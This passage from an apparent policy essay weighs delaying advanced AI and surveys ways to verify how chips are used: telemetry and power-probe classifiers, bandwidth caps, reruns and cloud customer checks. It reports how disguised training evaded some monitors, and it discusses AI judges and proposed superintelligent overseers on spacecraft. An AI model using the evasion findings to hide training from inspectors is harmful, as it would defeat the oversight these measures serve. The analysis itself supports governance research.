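| Every future year counts equally, and the future lasts a billion years | 10 million years |
| The same, but waiting adds a risk of extinction of one in 1,000 per year | About 10 years |
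| Each year counts 1 percent less than the year before | About 1 year |
| Only people alive now count, and the delay costs six million lives a year | About 13 years |

The last row compares 80 million lives (1 percent of the world's population) with six million lives a year, and counts every death as equally bad. Extinction would take more years of life from the young than most diseases do, so counting years of life lost instead of deaths would allow a longer delay.

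Bostrom's conclusion therefore rests on two premises about value and one about fact. Distant years must count as much as the present, people who do not exist yet must count too, and waiting must be safe. Many philosophers accept the first, since it seems arbitrary to value a life less because it comes later. The second is much more controversial. Ord places existential security before the long reflection because of the third. If a civilization still faced a yearly risk of one in 1,000 that faster progress could remove, it would gain little by waiting for centuries, even if it cared a great deal about the distant future.

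To be justified, a delay must also lower the risk, and a blunt restraint might not. The rules on cold medicine moved drug production elsewhere without measurably reducing drug use. If a cap on computing power sent dangerous research to less careful laboratories, the civilization would bear the losses from the delay without becoming safer, and the delay would not be justified under any row of the table.

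### A decade of control and centuries of control

In the blog post *'Long Reflection' Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson argues that a long reflection, which would prevent irreversible change for centuries, would require a strong world government that watched and restrained much of ordinary life. He observes that many small choices by separate people can add up, within a few decades, to changes that are impractical to reverse. On this view, the reflection would suppress the experiments and disagreements from which people learn what they value.

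The objection is very strong against any plan to keep every option open. It is weaker against a plan that forbids only a short list of projects, because a society could still change its laws, customs and technology a great deal. Hanson's best reply would be that the list would grow, because lock-in has no sharp boundary and officials could always find another project that seemed to belong on it.

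Controls on methamphetamine spread from bulk powder to the cold pills sold in shops because drug makers kept finding sources that the law had missed. By contrast, controls on virus research became narrower after 2017, when the government replaced a general pause with a review of the most dangerous cases. Officials could narrow the virus rules partly because scientists had to describe each experiment to get funding. The drug laws had no such descriptions to rely on, and Finlay and colleagues note that these laws could not separate people with colds from people making drugs.

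Restrictions can also last longer than planned. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to a voluntary 60-day pause, and it lasted a year. Epstein notes that the 2014 funding pause stayed in force for agencies other than HHS because none of them wrote the review policy that would have ended it.

The case for a blunt rule depends on how long the rule lasts. If a cap lowers annual growth by half a percentage point, output after ten years is about 5 percent lower than it would have been. Most of the people who bear that loss will live to see whether the cap worked, and they can vote to end it. After 300 years, the loss reaches 78 percent, and nobody who agreed to the cap is alive for most of that time. A person who counts only the interests of existing people could support the ten-year cap but would have almost no reason to support the 300-year one.

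Someone who accepts Bostrom's premises would give little weight to the lost output in either case, and should worry more about whoever enforces the cap. Suppose a government powerful enough to control the world's computers has a one in 1,000 chance each year of making its rule permanent. The chance is about 1 percent over ten years, which a large enough reduction in other risks could justify, but it rises to about 26 percent over 300 years. Permanent rule would likely bring the lock-in that the reflection was meant to prevent.

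## Putting judgment at the chokepoint

A cap on computing power stops so much legitimate work because counting the chips in a building doesn't show what they are used for. If inspectors could tell how chips were used, governments could restrict some uses and leave the rest alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of US export controls, which at the time covered advanced AI chips sold to more than a dozen countries. The controls were meant to limit military uses but also affected harmless users. If officials could verify what buyers did with the chips, they might do the same without restricting sales to whole countries.

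### Telling training from ordinary use

Training a model and running a finished one put different loads on a chip. A finished model processes a text in a single forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then an update that stores the new values. Training on a text therefore takes roughly three times as much energy as processing it with a finished model, and the update briefly lowers the chip's power draw.

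Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature and power draw. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of chip and built a classifier to recognize training. It was right 98.2 percent of the time and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other work. Over five rounds, they disguised training in new ways and improved the classifier in response. It detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that used several chips together, even when it had no examples of that disguise. In the hardest test, they used knowledge of how the classifier worked to design the disguises, and it detected only 43 to 87 percent of those it had no examples of.

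The chip's owner controls the software that reports these readings and could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore depend on tamper-resistant hardware that still has to be built. An inspector can avoid this problem by measuring the current from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip. From five seconds of measurements, they could distinguish between training, ordinary use of AI models and other computing with 97 percent accuracy.

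Gargiulo and Kulp tested the classifier against four ways of disguising training, each time withholding examples of that disguise from it. The classifier caught at least 99 percent of the training under three disguises and 48 to 88 percent under the fourth. An additional test raised the fourth figure to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, even when they evaded detection. But the inspector needs physical access to the chips and would probably have to monitor the site continuously.

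Both methods protect privacy because they measure electricity and activity, not data. For the same reason, they cannot distinguish a hospital training a diagnostic model from a company training a superintelligence. They could help enforce a treaty that bans large training runs but allows people to use existing models. They would not help against the weapons team, which does not need to train a model.

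### A list of approved uses

An inspector can record approved jobs and investigate anything that looks different, instead of trying to recognize every forbidden job. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests this on one H200 chip. The monitor learned only how the supply current behaves when the chip reads prompts, generates answers or stands idle. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second recordings of training, including disguised training. In a longer test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among approved work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

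One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate. But if the observed rate held for each of the 10,000 chips in a data centre, inspectors would face about 1,100 false alarms an hour. The same base-rate problem made the polygraph poor at finding spies. Inspectors could probably reduce the number by waiting until many chips raised an alarm together, because a large training run uses many chips at once.

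The recordings also have to be complete and free of hidden training. When Kimpson left idle chips out of the recordings, the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle, which at least made the mistake obvious. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training. Inspectors can check for this by running a known training job and seeing whether the monitor reacts, but Kimpson found that a corrupted monitor can still pass that check.

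A list of approved uses is hardest on people who do something new. A physicist's unusual simulation could trigger alarms until someone recorded and approved it, even though no one had reason to think it dangerous.

### Slow connections between groups of chips

Slow cables can limit training because a large run divides its data among many groups of chips. After each step, every group sends out its gradients, which are proposed corrections to the model's parameters, and receives the average across all groups. A group used only to answer questions needs to exchange only text.

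*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) works through an example based on Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one set of gradients is about 810 gigabytes. A training step took about 6.2 seconds, so each group of 128 H100 chips would have to send about 131 gigabytes per second. The same group would need only about 85 kilobytes per second to read text at full speed, roughly 1.5 million times less.

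Newer training methods exchange gradients less often and compress them. Scher and Thiergart assume that each of these changes reduces the traffic by a factor of 100, which leaves 13.1 megabytes per second. They suggest capping the connection at 125 kilobytes per second. It could still carry text, but training would take about 100 times as long even with the newer methods. Loading the model through such a connection would take 75 days, so owners would need to switch to a fast one periodically, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors would watch these changeovers with cameras but would not need to read any code.

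Further progress could close the gap. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports simulations in which a new method needed orders of magnitude less bandwidth than standard training. If methods reduced bandwidth by another factor of 100 beyond what Scher and Thiergart assumed, training would need about 131 kilobytes per second, and the suggested cap would barely slow it. Scher and Thiergart expect a gap to remain, partly because text compresses well too, but the cap would have to change as methods improved.

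People who generate images, sound or video would lose most, because their files are much larger than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest reserving some groups of chips for these uses, under closer supervision. Scientists could lose too, since a climate simulation may also depend on fast connections among many chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no published analysis of which cap would prevent the largest training runs and still permit legitimate scientific computing.

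### Rerunning a sample of the work

An inspector can find out which model and data a job used by rerunning it. The operator declares each job and hands over a cryptographic commitment, a short string that lets the inspector detect any later change to the records without revealing their contents. The inspector then reruns a random sample of jobs and compares the results. Harack describes a neutral data centre where this could happen. Both governments would build and guard it, and each would see only the results of the checks, not the other's data.

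A model's output is hard to reproduce exactly because AI chips round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. *DiFR* (2025) cites a test in which a model received the same input 1,000 times, with the random choice of words turned off, and produced 80 different outputs. The paper's own method measures how far an output departs from a trusted rerun, so the two don't have to match exactly. With 300 tokens of output, the method could almost always detect that a provider had substituted a compressed version of the model.

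Others have made exact repetition more practical. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary processor to exactly reproduce the matrix multiplications of several generations of Nvidia chips. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) sets out what an operator must record so that an inspector can repeat a model's answers exactly. The record includes the type of chip, the exact parameters and how the operator divided the model among chips.

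Rerunning randomly chosen jobs is a good way to expose large-scale cheating. If an operator misdescribes 1 percent of its jobs, 300 reruns have about a 95 percent chance of exposing at least one false description. But if only one job in a million is used to design a dangerous virus, 300 reruns have a 0.03 percent chance of including it.

A successful rerun proves only that the operator described the computation correctly. Someone still has to decide whether the computation is dangerous, and an AI judge might eventually do so. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure processors that would issue "receipts" showing what data the chips processed and how. An AI agent could one day examine the details for the inspector and report only its conclusion, which would keep the operator's secrets private. The agent would have evidence that the operator could not simply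 make up, but both sides would first have to trust the agent and the hardware.

### Checking the customer

Many companies rent their chips from cloud providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that these providers could keep records, verify customers' activities and sometimes cut off access, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. Providers' billing and technical data show how much computing power a customer used and can probably show whether it went into a large training run. To learn what data the customer trained on or whether it tested the model for safety, the provider would currently need access to the customer's code and data.

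Identity checks add evidence that isn't in the computation, as tiered access does for scientists. A 2023 US executive order required cloud providers to check the identities of foreign customers, but the government revoked it in January 2025. Customers can avoid such checks by dividing a job among several providers or buying their own chips.

Checking everyone who sends questions to a finished model is harder still. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that providers would have to deal with huge numbers of small, often automated requests instead of a few large training jobs. Monitoring each request would also intrude much further on people's privacy. None of the 20 mechanisms in that study is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

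### How ready the methods are, and what they reveal

| Method | What inspectors learn | Readiness | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling training from use | The kind of computation | Usable with cooperative operators; less certain against disguise | Low, though outside probes need access to the site |
| List of approved uses | Whether the work resembles an approved job | Tested on one chip | Low, but inspectors need temporary access to the hardware |
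| Slow connections | How fast groups of chips can exchange data | Less than two years, according to Scher and Thiergart | Inspections and cameras, but no access to code |
| Rerunning samples | Which model, data and code the operator used | Needs further research | High, unless a neutral data centre protects the secrets |
| Customer checks | Who is renting the chips, and how many | Needs engineering and coordination between providers | Identity, ownership and stated purpose |

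Most of the readiness ratings follow Ansari, who wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested workload classification against deliberate disguise. Rahman and Tajdari, Gargiulo and Kulp, and Kimpson have since done so, and their results are encouraging. But Kimpson's study and Gargiulo and Kulp's each used a single chip, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the monitor.

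Ansari rates chips with built-in connection limits as speculative, while Scher and Thiergart estimate less than two years, mostly because they consider different equipment. Scher and Thiergart would add special network switches to existing data centres, while the speculative version requires new chips, which are slow to arrive. Ansari cites an estimate that built-in meters for counting operations, for example, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By then, more countries may be making advanced chips, and governments would have less control over who gets them.

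Harack likewise concludes that governments can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could probably do so after a few years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, three that use technology and three that rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. They expect that operators could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Governments could start using the other three sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

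The methods that protect privacy best generally reveal least about a project's purpose. A power probe, for example, reveals no trade secrets but cannot identify a weapon. Giving inspectors access to the data and code would allow a much better judgment, but it would also give them a great deal of power and expose the work of honest companies to theft. To limit these dangers, Baker and colleagues would oversee only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. That would spare small laboratories but also miss a small weapons team.

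### Two ways to combine a limit and a judge

Suppose a government has both a computing limit and an AI judge, and has to decide what happens when they disagree. In the example with hidden aims, the limit holds 95 of the 100 dangerous projects and 49,905 legitimate ones. The judge detects 60 percent of the dangerous projects and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the legitimate ones. The calculation assumes the limit's errors and the judge's errors are independent.

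If the judge is allowed to release projects that the limit blocks, a project stays blocked only when both would stop it. The number of legitimate projects stopped falls to about 499. But the judge also releases 38 of the 95 dangerous projects that the limit blocks. With the five that the limit missed, 43 dangerous projects get through.

If either the limit or the judge can block a project, only about two dangerous projects pass, because each has to get past both. The limit still stops 49,905 legitimate projects and the judge blocks 1 percent of the rest, so together they block about 59,400.

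| Arrangement | Dangerous projects stopped | Dangerous projects missed | Legitimate projects stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60 | 40 | 9,999 |
| Limit alone | 95 | 5 | 49,905 |
| Judge may release | 57 | 43 | 499 |
| Release only on proof of safety | 90 | 10 | 24,953 |
| Either may block | 98 | 2 | 59,405 |

Letting the judge exempt projects from the limit brings back the judge's weakness, because a team with a convincing enough story can get an exemption. The combination misses more of the dangerous projects than the judge does alone.

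Putting judgment at the chokepoint may still be worthwhile. Compared with the judge alone, it stops three fewer dangerous projects but blocks 9,500 fewer legitimate ones. Leaving aside the proof requirement for now, it is the best choice for anyone who would give up between about 9 and 1,300 legitimate projects to stop one dangerous one. The limit alone is best between about 1,300 and 3,170, and letting either the judge or the limit block a project is best above that. The judge alone is never the best choice, although it was for some people when the only options were the judge and the limit.

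Requiring positive proof of safety lies between these arrangements. A judge with the power to release normally releases a project if it finds nothing wrong. Under a proof requirement, the project stays on hold until the applicant shows that it is harmless, using evidence that others can check, such as a rerun of the computation or an inspection of the laboratory. If half of the legitimate projects can meet this standard and 5 percent of the dangerous ones can fake it, about 24,950 legitimate projects remain blocked and about 10 dangerous ones pass. With these invented numbers, the proof requirement is the best arrangement for anyone whose exchange rate is between about 735 and 4,450. Many of the blocked projects would belong to honest researchers who lack the money or connections to document their work.

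Assuming independence favors the release arrangement, because the projects that a computing limit holds are mostly large and their owners can afford better disguises. If the judge detected only 30 percent of the dangerous projects among them, about 72 dangerous projects would pass in total. Letting either the judge or the limit block a project is much safer in this respect, because the limit would still block 95 dangerous projects even if the judge missed every one.

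The comparison changes if the judge detects 99 percent of the dangerous projects, as it did when applicants were honest. The release arrangement would then miss only about six of them and still stop only 499 legitimate projects. Governments therefore have a strong reason to give the judge evidence that applicants do not control before giving it the power to release.

### An overseer aboard every craft

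Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) is the fullest proposal for putting an AI judge at a chokepoint, in this case departure from the solar system. Every craft that leaves would have to carry a superintelligent overseer with a narrow code, which would require settlers to respect property rights and forbid them to destroy the universe or create astronomical amounts of suffering. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government limited to enforcing contracts, protecting property and defending its citizens.

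Distance is the main reason for sending the overseer along. If an aggressor conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years, and each might prefer to strengthen its own defences and leave punishment to others. If stars are easier to defend than to conquer, most settlements could live in peace without a common government, but a single settlement could still harm all the others. Settlers might waste enormous resources in a race to claim more. A reckless civilization might set off vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would destroy all particles in a bubble expanding at the speed of light. A cruel civilization might create vast suffering that outsiders could not stop.

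Forethought wants every inhabited star system to have an overseer that enforces the code with 100 percent reliability, because even tiny risks would add up across so many systems. It concedes that nobody can achieve this today, but thinks backups, error correction and mathematically verified software may eventually make it possible.

The overseer would keep enough power to defeat any challenger in its colony. It would monitor heavy industry, computing and the creation of new superintelligences, and require every departing craft to carry a copy of the overseer. These copies would extend the restraint to other stars, beyond the reach of energy limits in the solar system. The overseer could inspect factories and computers itself, so it would be much harder to deceive than a judge that reads project descriptions. It could also enforce agreements between distant settlements, which might otherwise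 take millions of years to discover that a partner had cheated.

Forethought concedes that sending out such overseers would be a lock-in event. A code that was too broad or too hard to change could prevent moral and social progress everywhere. If it was too narrow, people would find ways around it, and if it was too easy to change, they could rewrite it for their own purposes. The essay proposes letting legitimate authorities update the code, and suggests delaying departures until people have settled the design and rules after enough reflection. Something other than the overseer would therefore have to keep craft from leaving during a long reflection, until people had agreed on what the overseer should enforce.

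Another drawback is that identical overseers would share any flaw. Using different designs would reduce this danger but make it more likely that at least one was faulty. If each design independently has a 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw, a single design has a 1 percent chance of failing everywhere. With ten designs, failure everywhere is almost impossible, but there is about a 9.6 percent chance that at least one fails. Ten designs are safer if the worst danger is an overseer that turns against its own colony, but a single design is safer against vacuum decay, because one failure anywhere would be enough to cause it.

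The overseers would also have to watch people closely and might need to monitor every large industrial facility. Forethought accepts that this would make the future worse for people with certain ideas of freedom and privacy. Colonies would otherwise govern themselves. The overseers could switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, but nothing would then prevent a colony from creating astronomical suffering.

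Forethought would not trust any present government with this much surveillance, because technology used to find terrorists can also be used to find dissidents. It supports the proposal only with strong guarantees that the overseer would enforce nothing beyond the narrow code, and without them it "would probably oppose" the proposal.

Such a guarantee may be very hard to get. Scher and Thiergart considered a more modest idea, in which governments agree on rules of behaviour for their AI systems, including a refusal to help break international agreements, and check that each other's systems follow them. They estimated that this would take "1-100? years" to develop, and thought it might not be feasible in time for much more advanced systems. For the nightwatchman, people would have to establish that a superintelligence would keep to its code for millions of years, in places where nobody on Earth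 could correct it in time.
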